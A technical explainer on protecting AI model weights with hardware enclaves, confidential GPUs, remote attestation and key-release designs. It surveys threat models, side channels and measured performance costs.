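# Hardware enclaves and split keys for protecting AI models: threat models and side-channel attacks

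## How enclaves and memory encryption work

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated area of a computer. The operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one server) and even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change its contents. Early enclaves were used for small tasks such as fingerprint matching, password vaults and copy protection for films. Cloud companies now rent out enclaves large enough for databases and AI models. AI developers mainly need to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

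A split key is a decryption key divided into shares held by different parties, and a set number of them must cooperate to use it. This protects against someone bribing, coercing or robbing a single key holder, a danger that enclaves don't remove.

### Why a running model lies open

Encryption protects data on a disk or network, but the protection ends when a processor has to work on the data. Running a trained model (inference) consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, layer after layer, which requires the unencrypted values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, therefore treats full decryption as a requirement. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove this requirement in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at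 scale. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of such cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude.

On an ordinary cloud server, the decrypted weights sit in memory that the hypervisor can read. Cloud companies use background checks and access audits to restrict which employees can use that access. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these controls are administrative and don't change the architecture. Confidential computing, the usual name for protecting data in use, enforces the restriction in the chip instead. The host (the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, together with the operator who controls them) still schedules the work and supplies memory, disk and network, but it should no longer be able to read the protected data.

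### Process enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. The developer runs the sensitive code, such as the routine that handles a key, in an enclave, while the rest of the program and the operating system stay outside. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is an enclave that contains an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging.

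The choice between SGX and a CVM is mostly a trade-off between convenience and how much code the owner has to trust. According to Forough and colleagues, SGX has the narrowest trust boundary, while a CVM can run an existing service mostly unchanged but requires the owner to trust much more software. That software includes the CVM's kernel, along with any bugs in it. The difference has narrowed somewhat because developers have also begun to pack whole applications into SGX enclaves.

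TDX adds another piece of trusted software, an Intel-written module that sits between the hypervisor and the protected machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's review of the module's code, done in collaboration with Intel. The paper reports that the module grew by 34,862 lines of code between versions 1.0 and 1.5. The reviewers found one flaw that let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected machine completely, and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has since fixed all five.

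### Launch and measurement

An AMD server launches a CVM through its Secure Processor, a small ARM microcontroller with its own firmware on the same die as the main cores. The Secure Processor generates a fresh random encryption key for the new virtual machine (the guest) and loads it into the memory controller over a path the hypervisor cannot reach.

The hypervisor then hands over the guest's initial memory in pages of 4 kilobytes: boot firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. For each page the Secure Processor updates a running hash:

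m_i = SHA-384( m_(i−1) ‖ SHA-384(page_i) ‖ address_i ‖ type_i ‖ permissions_i )

Here m_(i−1) is the hash so far and ‖ joins the fields. The final value is the measurement, which identifies the software the enclave started with. Each hash includes the previous one, so changing a single byte, an address or the loading order changes the measurement. To recognise the right value, the customer has to compute it beforehand from their own build, which must be reproducible byte for byte because even a different timestamp in one binary would change the result.

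The measurement stops at boot, so it does not cover files on a disk that the guest mounts later, code that it downloads, or model weights that arrive after boot. TDX partly remedies this with extra registers, which code inside the virtual machine can extend with hashes of whatever it loads later.

By default, a tampered image will also run, and the customer learns of the tampering only by checking the measurement. To stop such an image from running, the owner can sign the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor then will not complete the launch of any image with a different measurement.

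### Isolation while the guest runs

Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from tampering with a guest's memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical page backs each guest address. Without decrypting anything, it could swap one page for another, map two guest addresses to the same page, or restore an old copy. Guarding against this requires both integrity, which means that nobody can alter memory unnoticed, and freshness, which means that memory returns the latest value written. AMD's white paper introducing SEV-SNP (2020) combines the two in the rule that a guest reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an exception.

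SEV-SNP enforces the rule with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every physical page. The entry records the page's owner, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. Suppose a guest has stored a secret at address A, in physical page X, and the hypervisor redirects A to page Y without telling the guest. The hypervisor must first register Y in the table, and the hardware always marks a newly registered page as not yet accepted. When the guest next reads A, the processor raises an exception because Y has not been accepted. The guest had already accepted a page at A, so the exception indicates that someone has replaced that page, and the guest should stop.

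Intel's TDX gives each virtual machine its own key and tags every 64-byte line of memory with an ownership bit. Intel's SGX instead uses a single key for all the enclaves on a machine and separates them with access checks inside the processor (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

The hardware uses AMD's table to check the hypervisor's writes to guest pages but not its reads, on the reasoning that the hypervisor would see only ciphertext.

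### Equal values, equal ciphertexts

The encryption itself takes place at the edge of the chip. Inside the processor, in registers and caches, data is in plain form; an AES engine in the memory controller encrypts whatever leaves for the memory modules and decrypts whatever returns. The engine works on blocks of 16 bytes. In AMD's scheme a block P at physical address a becomes

C = E_K( P ⊕ T_a ) ⊕ T_a

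where E_K is AES under the guest's key K, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and T_a is a "tweak" that the hardware computes from the address. Because of the tweak, a zero at one address looks different from a zero at another, and an attacker gains nothing by copying blocks around.

While the guest runs, though, K and T_a do not change. For a given address the ciphertext therefore depends on the plaintext alone, which makes this deterministic memory encryption: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A toy example, with made-up ciphertexts, shows the leak. A guest writes three times to address A:

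| Write | Value | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 9c41… |
| Second | 1 | 27e8… |
| Third | 0 | 9c41… |

An onlooker who cannot decrypt anything can still tell that the first and third values are equal. If they know that the first was 0, perhaps because the program always starts that way, they know the third as well. AMD (2022) described this inference in guidance for programmers. With enough observations, the onlooker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their values for each address, though this is practical only when there are few possible values.

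Cryptographic keys are hard to protect because programs often use them one bit at a time. AMD gives the example of a signature routine that swaps two stored numbers if the next bit of the secret key is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. A programmer can prevent timing attacks by making both branches take exactly the same time, but an attacker who watches the ciphertexts can still learn the bit by seeing whether they change.

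Programmers can break the pattern by storing a counter next to the secret, mixing in a new random value at each write, or writing the result to a new location. Intel (2026), whose memory encryption has the same property, warns in a technical paper that adding randomness just once only makes the dictionary larger. All these fixes require someone to find and rewrite the sensitive code, and most use extra memory.

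Ciphertext Hiding is AMD's hardware remedy. When enabled, it stops the memory controller from returning a guest's ciphertext to anyone but its owner, so the hypervisor reads only repeated 0xff bytes. AMD's table of SEV features by processor generation first lists it for the EPYC 8005 series. Linux support followed in September 2025, when Christopherson (2025), an engineer at Google, accepted AMD's patch series *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support* for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A guest can require the feature as a condition of launch. Older processors lack it, and a host can leave it off for guests that do not require it. Intel's server chips also return a fixed pattern when the hypervisor tries to read a guest's ciphertext.

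Neither company's measure changes the encryption. Ciphertext still repeats on the wires to the memory modules, so an attacker who taps those wires can keep building the dictionary.

### Why server chips gave up the integrity tree

The first version of SGX also defended against that attacker. Its memory encryption engine kept an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks over the whole protected region. Each block of memory had an authentication code (a short keyed checksum) and a counter that increased with every write. The counters were also stored in ordinary memory, so another layer of counters protected them, and so on up to a few at the top that never left the chip. If an attacker restored an old block and its old authentication code, the check would fail because the counters above the block had increased.

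The tree did not scale well, because both ways of covering more memory had drawbacks, as Johnson and colleagues, all Intel engineers, explain. Intel could enlarge the storage on the chip, which increases coverage only in proportion, or add another level to the tree, which multiplies coverage by eight but takes up more memory and adds another fetch. Programs that used a lot of protected memory were already slow, since each access could require fetching several levels of the tree over the memory bus.

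*SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new enclave design, says early enclaves could use 128 to 256 megabytes of memory in practice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, nearly 800 times the upper limit for early enclaves.

Intel dropped the integrity tree from its server chips and encrypted memory with AES-XTS, a deterministic scheme. This left only a small encryption delay on each memory access. According to Intel, protected memory on its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors rose to 512 gigabytes per chip, or a terabyte on a two-socket server.

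The price shows up in the two comparisons that Intel's engineers have published, in 2021 and 2026. Against hostile software all the variants come out as protected. Against someone with access to the hardware they differ:

| What the physical attacker tries | Early SGX | Server SGX and TDX, basic mode | Server SGX and TDX with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
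| Altering data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Replaying old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

"Partly protected" in the first row means that the data stays secret from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, for example by stealing a memory module, but not from one who watches it change. The cryptographic integrity mode stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory to detect altered data. It cannot detect old data that is put back with its old code, because no counter records which version is the latest. The codes also take up space that would otherwise be used for error correction.

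*SecScale* treats replay as possible on server SGX without qualification. Intel's account limits it to attackers who tamper with the memory hardware, and the mechanism supports this. The hardware marks each line that an enclave has written, and firmware checks at boot that no two addresses lead to the same protected memory, so hostile software alone should not be able to put old data back.

### Remote attestation

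All of this happens on someone else's machine, where the customer cannot watch. Remote attestation gives them evidence, in the form of a report that tells a distant party which hardware and software an enclave is running. A key held in the chip, the attestation key, signs it. On SEV-SNP the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends the guest a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
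2. The guest asks the Secure Processor for a report and passes along 64 bytes of its own choosing, typically a hash that covers the random number and a newly made public key.
3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the launch policy, the firmware versions and the state of the platform (including whether Ciphertext Hiding is on), and signs the whole. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware version.
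4. The customer fetches AMD's certificates for that chip, verifies the signature, and compares each field with what they expect.

If everything matches, the customer knows that the public key belongs to the enclave and can send it secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model.

TDX adds a step to attestation. The processor first produces a local report. An SGX enclave on the same machine, called the quoting enclave, then checks the report and signs the version that is sent out. Trust in a TDX report therefore depends on SGX.

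The fourth step is easy to do badly. A valid signature shows only that the report comes from a genuine chip. A backdoored image also gets a valid report, so the customer has to recognise that its measurement is wrong. The report also doesn't cover anything that happens to the guest afterwards. Swidowski and colleagues insist that the decision to trust an environment belongs to the customer, even when another company does the checking.

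Enclave security also depends on keeping the attestation key secret. Anyone who steals it can pass off an unprotected machine as an enclave. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have already extracted the secret from which the key is derived on first-generation SEV-SNP chips by exploiting a chain of firmware flaws.

An attestation report identifies a chip but does not show who has physical control of it. Intel (2025) suggests that platform owners address this by showing which machines' certificates they hold.

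### Which attackers count

A threat model is a statement of which attackers, with which powers, a defence should stop, and which it leaves out. The makers of server enclaves draw the line in broadly similar places:

| Attacker | Powers | Usual position of the chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Breaks into the host over the network, or attacks the guest's own software | In scope when the attack comes through the host; flaws in the guest's software are the customer's responsibility |
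| Other tenant | Runs a virtual machine on the same server and may break out of it | In scope, apart from many side channels |
| Host administrator | Controls the hypervisor, operating system and firmware | In scope, and the central case; can still switch the guest off |
| Person with physical access | Removes memory modules, or fits an interposer, a small circuit board between a module and its slot | Removed modules in scope; most attacks on a running machine out of scope |
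| Chip maker | Designs the chip, writes its firmware and guards the root signing keys | Out of scope: everyone has to trust the maker |
| Corrupt key holder | Has a legitimate copy of the decryption key | Out of scope: an enclave has no control over copies of a key elsewhere |

AMD and Intel differ on which physical attacks their memory encryption can block. AMD says its encryption can block a cold boot attack, in which someone analyses memory chips offline. It excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, which it describes as very complex and requiring local access, but researchers with cheap interposers have since disputed that judgement. In its white paper on TDX, Intel promised some defence against an attacker who captures or modifies memory traffic, but none against replay. Buyers can easily miss these exclusions. RAND's guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves,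 and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the chip makers' own documents contradict.

Asad and colleagues observe that the company operating the hypervisor typically also houses the server, so a cloud customer trusts the company to house the server but not to operate the hypervisor. That trust may be reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. It is much harder to defend when a developer installs a model on a customer's own premises, because the customer owns the building and might want to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such installations as a use for confidential inference. Bringing physical attacks into the threat model would require new enclave designs, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a workshop paper.

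### Side channels

A side channel is a leak through something other than an intended output. The ciphertext patterns above are one kind. The others that matter for enclaves are these:

- Timing. An operation takes longer for some secrets than for others, and the host can time it from outside.
- Caches. Programs on one processor share small, fast stores of recently used data. An attacker fills or empties part of a cache, waits, and measures which parts the victim has touched.
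- Page accesses. The hypervisor manages memory and so can see which 4-kilobyte pages a guest uses and in what order, though not what they hold.
- Speculative execution. Processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. Wrong guesses leave traces in the caches, sometimes of data that the program had no right to read.
- Single-stepping. The host interrupts the guest after every instruction or so, which sharpens most other measurements.
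- Performance counters and power use. The processor's own statistics, or the electricity it draws, vary with the code and the data.

Chip makers mostly leave it to programmers to defend against side-channel attacks. AMD stated in 2020 that its hardware did not specifically prevent cache attacks, and that sensitive code should follow the usual precautions. It also excluded protection against fingerprinting, which uses side-channel traces to try to identify the program a guest is running, because it considered a customer's data usually more sensitive than the identity of their software. Later AMD chips hide performance counters from the hypervisor, and the company lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as new in its EPYC 9006 generation, though that phrase doesn't specify which attacks.

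Intel acknowledges that the TDX mechanism that stops hostile software from exploiting conflicting cache entries also lets an attacker track a guest's memory accesses more precisely, down to a single 64-byte line. Google excluded leaks of memory access patterns from its review of TDX, but described them as a known risk.

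## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

The enclaves described so far protect a server's main processor, but large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. A GPU connects to the server over PCIe, a link that the host controls, and the host can normally read the GPU's memory. A CVM that passed its weights to an ordinary GPU would therefore expose them to the operator. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) were the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode, and NVIDIA kept the mode in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300).

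NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the design. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent analysis earlier titled *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, worked on an H100 server. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between CPU and GPU, intercepted library calls made by the closed-source parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

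### From disk to GPU memory

The weights start as an encrypted file on disk, which the host can copy but not read. The CVM gets the file's key only after passing attestation, as the next section explains, and decrypts the weights into its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the weights reach it by a detour:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, opens an authenticated session with the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol for verifying devices. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 keys, 32 of them for bulk copies.
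2. Software in the CVM encrypts the weights again with one of these keys. It puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
4. The GPU's cores compute with the decrypted weights. Results return to the CVM through the same kind of buffer, again encrypted.

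Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects an old ciphertext the host resends. Traffic on this link therefore has the freshness guarantee that server memory encryption no longer provides.

Part of this account is inferred, because the NVIDIA software that moves the weights is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see only that it requested the expected keys and called a standard encryption library. Two later performance studies support their inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes while a GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes to the CPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) switched off the CPU's fast encryption instructions, and transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

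### Shutting out the host and proving the GPU genuine

Encrypting the transfers would achieve little if the host could read the GPU's memory directly. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host's access to the protected region of memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested how well the registers were hidden by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. They found that 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned values. NVIDIA has published no specification for its registers, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving those fields exposed is harmless.

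The CVM must also verify that it is connected to a real GPU in confidential mode. The GPU's attestation works much like that of SEV-SNP, with a signing key derived from a fused secret and the firmware, but the verifier runs inside the CVM. The verifier compares the report's 64 measurements with reference values from NVIDIA and checks online that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificates. If both checks pass, the CVM can start using the GPU.

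A remote customer also needs evidence about the CVM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes a service that checks evidence from the GPU and CPU together before the CVM receives a model's decryption key. Researchers have since forged such combined evidence with devices described in a later section.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

The weights in GPU memory are most likely unencrypted on both generations. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that Hopper and Blackwell restrict access to that memory but leave the weights in plaintext. The GPU reads the weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and they argue that encryption would slow each read too much. Yin and Wang give the same account of the B300. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell had introduced memory encryption,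 but they had tested only an H100.

Yin and Wang's timings are consistent with data being left unencrypted in the GPU's memory. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only 0.12% longer in confidential mode. The timings don't prove this, because fast encryption hardware might add just as little delay, and a test that concentrated on memory access ran about 9% slower.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

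The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so servers split them across several, connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and by switches called NVSwitches. Hopper's confidential mode originally covered a single GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer all eight GPUs in a server and the switches. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. The data is safe from other customers, who have no access to those links, but not from someone who can tap them.

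Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets several customers using confidential computing share a server, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed the B200 for single-GPU use (NVIDIA, 2025). In 2026, Yin and Wang set up two such customers on one B300 server, each with two GPUs, and neither could see the other's GPUs. Data moved between the GPUs in one pair at 510 gigabytes per second.

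They also found that attestation doesn't cover Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up the groups and the switches' routing tables. The customer can check the GPUs and the CVM, but cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running or where the routing tables send the traffic.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers for both generations in February 2026, when Linux received its first pieces of support for TDISP and IDE. These newer standards would let the GPU read the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, but the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards.

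### What the protection costs

Measured losses in throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, range from almost nothing to more than half. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. In the table, the batch size is the number of requests the GPU processes together.

| Study | What it compared | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B on one H100, using confidential and ordinary machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud | About 4 to 8% |
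| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, with 128-token prompts and answers | 62.8% at batch size 1, 35% at 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | Several models on one to eight B200s, in paired runs on one server | About 1 to 3% when well configured; 30 to 40% with stock software |
| Yin and Wang | Several models on one B300, with the serving program vLLM at its default settings | 13 to 27% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 397B on a B300 server, with software adapted to confidential mode | 1.0 to 7.5% |

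Asad and Grunseid's comparison is the best controlled. They kept the server, disks and GPUs the same and changed only the confidential-computing settings. They also rebooted between runs, because a less careful earlier run had shown a 16% loss for a workload that actually loses 2%. Chrapek and colleagues rented two types of machine, so some of the difference they measured may come from the machines. Yin and Wang's main figures each come from a single run. The three Blackwell studies come from Confidential.ai, Phala and NVIDIA, which all have a commercial interest in the technology.

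Batch size matters because much of the cost is fixed. To produce the next token for every request in a batch, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one job took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, which gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of jobs submitted × 12 microseconds

In a test of a 9-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 8, vLLM submitted about 185 jobs per step. The estimated added delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. A larger batch gives the GPU more work in each step without adding many jobs, so the delay takes up a smaller share of the step. Software can also record the series of jobs and submit them all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 jobs, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04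 times.

Most of the 30 to 40% loss on stock software comes instead from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving programs normally do this while the GPU starts on the next token. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. With Qwen3-8B on one B200, the stock version of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39%. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying to a separate thread and applied other patches. With these changes, a different model with 72 billion parameters stayed within 0.6% of normal speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests, although one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%.

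Yin and Wang attribute more of the loss to small copies into the GPU, which each take roughly 330 microseconds to set up. Asad and Grunseid measured only 3 to 6 microseconds for the encryption setup of a small transfer. The two teams have not reconciled these figures, but both found the GPU's arithmetic practically unaffected, and both recovered much of the loss through software changes. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap for one model by turning off a default scheduling option. They also found that the relative loss grows as GPUs get faster, because the link to the CPU does not speed up with them. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300.

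With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that batching does not remove. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, direct copies between B200s lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. The effect on users depends on how the software divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must combine partial results at every layer. A 229-billion-parameter model divided this way lost about 3% of its performance on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the eight GPUs' throughput.

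The GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads the prompt, so long answers spread the resulting delay over more tokens. On the eight-GPU server, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. During training, the GPUs exchange data throughout, and steps took 11 to 13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers.

### What the GPU's protection depends on

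NVIDIA's confidential mode does not work without a CPU enclave. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel TDX or AMD SEV as a requirement. It recommends, but does not require, SEV-SNP, the version of AMD SEV that protects memory integrity. The CVM holds the decrypted weights before they go to the GPU, keeps the session keys, and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the CVM does not need to attack the GPU, so the flaws in Intel's and AMD's enclaves described in later sections also endanger models running on NVIDIA hardware.

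The threat model covers someone who taps or alters PCIe traffic, or even removes the GPU from its slot. It excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, since the memory sits in the same package as the processor under dense layers of wiring. Jain and colleagues take it more seriously because a successful probe would expose the weights in plaintext, though they did not carry out such an attack. Their software scatters the weights across memory so that a raw copy is harder to piece together. They say this is meant to make an attack more difficult, not to guarantee secrecy. A split key would not help against this attacker, since its holders would already have unlocked the model.

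The security of the rest of the design is hard to judge from outside because most of the GPU's firmware is secret. Even so, Gu and colleagues found several weaknesses in the traffic they could inspect. Commands to the GPU's control processor are encrypted but their headers are not, so the host can follow the activity. The host might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the unencrypted queue pointers. It can infer the size of large transfers from how long they take. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, so the host could tamper with it. None of these problems, which the researchers reported to NVIDIA, exposed a model's weights.

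### Other accelerators and designs without a CPU enclave

Public information on other makers' chips is patchy. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack essay by elsiejang1 written no earlier than November 2025, reported that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing, but this is weak evidence about their status in late 2026. Support on other chips matters because AI companies run their models on several kinds of chip, and a thief needs to find only one poorly protected copy of the weights. Anthropic, for example, uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia as well as NVIDIA GPUs. Among NVIDIA's older chips, the widely used A100 has no confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across a whole rack for Rubin, the company's newest generation.

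*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. It uses Huawei's Ascend 910A, a type of AI accelerator known as a neural processing unit (NPU). The owners of the model and the data encrypt both before sending them, and the host only passes them along. Before decrypting anything, the NPU removes the memory mappings through which the host could reach the model, the data or the working space. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access to them.

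Software on the host writes the list of tasks that the NPU carries out, so a malicious host could still add a task that copies the weights out. To prevent this, the NPU checks the task list and the program for each operation before the model starts, a step called task attestation. NVIDIA's design has less need for this check because the software that issues the tasks runs inside the CVM.

Ascend-CC required changes to the firmware and drivers but no new hardware. It slowed inference by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the threat model excludes side-channel attacks. Users must trust one chip maker instead of the two that NVIDIA's customers trust, but that company's firmware enforces all the protections.

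An earlier design for the British company Graphcore's accelerator also worked without a CPU enclave. As Dhar and colleagues describe it, a special compiler turns the model into an encrypted program in a clean room and sends it straight to the device. The design needed extensive hardware changes and prevented developers from using AI software interactively, as they normally do. Ascend-CC avoids both drawbacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard covered later, singles out Ascend-CC as a promising direction for future accelerators.

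## Releasing a model's key only to a verified machine

An attestation report protects a model's encrypted weights only if whoever holds the decryption key withholds it until they have checked the report against a policy. Handing over the key only after this check is called key release.

Suppose a developer sells a model to a bank that insists on running it on its own servers. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic distinguish between the model's owner, the owner of the input data, and the provider of the machines. Here the bank is both data owner and provider. The developer wants to keep the weights from the bank, and the bank wants to keep its clients' records from the developer. The developer's software might also be malicious and attack the bank's servers, a risk that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out.

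### From encrypted file to running model

The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key. The second key stays in a key management system (KMS), a server that uses keys on request but does not give them out. Access to the weights then depends on permission under the KMS's policy rather than on knowing a key.

The encrypted file can sit on ordinary storage at the bank. A thief could still steal it and keep it until someone breaks into the KMS or breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and that weights are large enough to make this limit a practical concern.

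Next, the two sides agree on the software that will run in the CVM and record the software's measurement. This software is a general-purpose loader that decrypts and runs a model. It must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because the image is not encrypted and the bank could extract them. Both sides have reason to inspect the loader, since a malicious one could leak the weights to the bank or the bank's data to the developer.

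Reading the source code is not enough to confirm what the compiled program contains, because whoever compiles it could add something. With a reproducible build, both sides can compile the code and compare the results. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference architecture for confidential AI, expects most parties to agree instead on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and to reserve source review for the most sensitive deployments.

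The bank then launches the CVM. The following exchange combines Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design with NVIDIA's:

1. Software inside the CVM makes a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It collects signed attestation reports from the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's report covers the new public key.
3. It sends the reports and the wrapped data key to the developer's key broker, a server that handles requests for keys. The messages pass through the bank's host, which carries all the CVM's traffic.
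4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved values. It can pass part of this work to services run by NVIDIA or Intel.
5. If everything matches the policy, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the CVM's public key.
6. The CVM recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

In NVIDIA's version, a successful check produces a token, which the CVM exchanges for the key. The KMS encrypts the data key for that CVM, so the bank's host can relay the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it.

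The policy must also refuse any CVM launched in debug mode, which lets the host inspect the software as it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the loader can decrypt the weights in that mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too.

### Who is trusted with what

NVIDIA's trust table sets out the roles. In this example the bank fills two of them, data owner and platform operator.

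| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, CVM image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Approved users, rules for handling data | Deciding what data may enter | Decrypted weights, model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage | Keeping the service running | Decrypted weights, model keys, the CVM's memory |
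| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Correct tools and patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts, logging | Following the data owner's rules | Decrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, release policy, KMS | Enforcing the policy and keeping records | Running the servers, by default |

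In the table, only the model provider and the key-release authority are not barred from the weights or their keys. The threats that NVIDIA says its design does not cover are a compromised key-release administrator, a malicious image from the model provider, flaws in the inference code, an application that logs private data, side channels and physical attacks.

Of the excluded attacks, a malicious image would mainly hurt the bank, which can protect itself by inspecting and rebuilding the loader. Physical attacks mainly threaten the developer, since the bank houses the servers. NVIDIA's design should stop the bank's administrators from reading the weights with their normal tools, but NVIDIA does not promise that it will stop a bank that is willing to open a server.

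### The key-release authority as a single point of failure

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come from the system's components, such as a processor flaw, a broken cipher or a part that someone tampered with before delivery. Builders can search for flaws and install patches, but they depend on other companies to make the repairs. Introduced risks come from how builders design and configure the system, so they can prevent these themselves.

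Several introduced risks concern the KMS. An attacker who controls it can decrypt a copy of the encrypted weights without attacking an enclave. Even a correct policy does not protect the weights if the attacker can edit it. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and changes the policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt. An administrator who can edit the policy is therefore as sensitive a target as the key, as are their laptop and passwords.

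The developer can run the KMS in three places:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service | Often has built-in support for checking enclaves | The cloud company, or whoever takes over the developer's account, can get around the policy |
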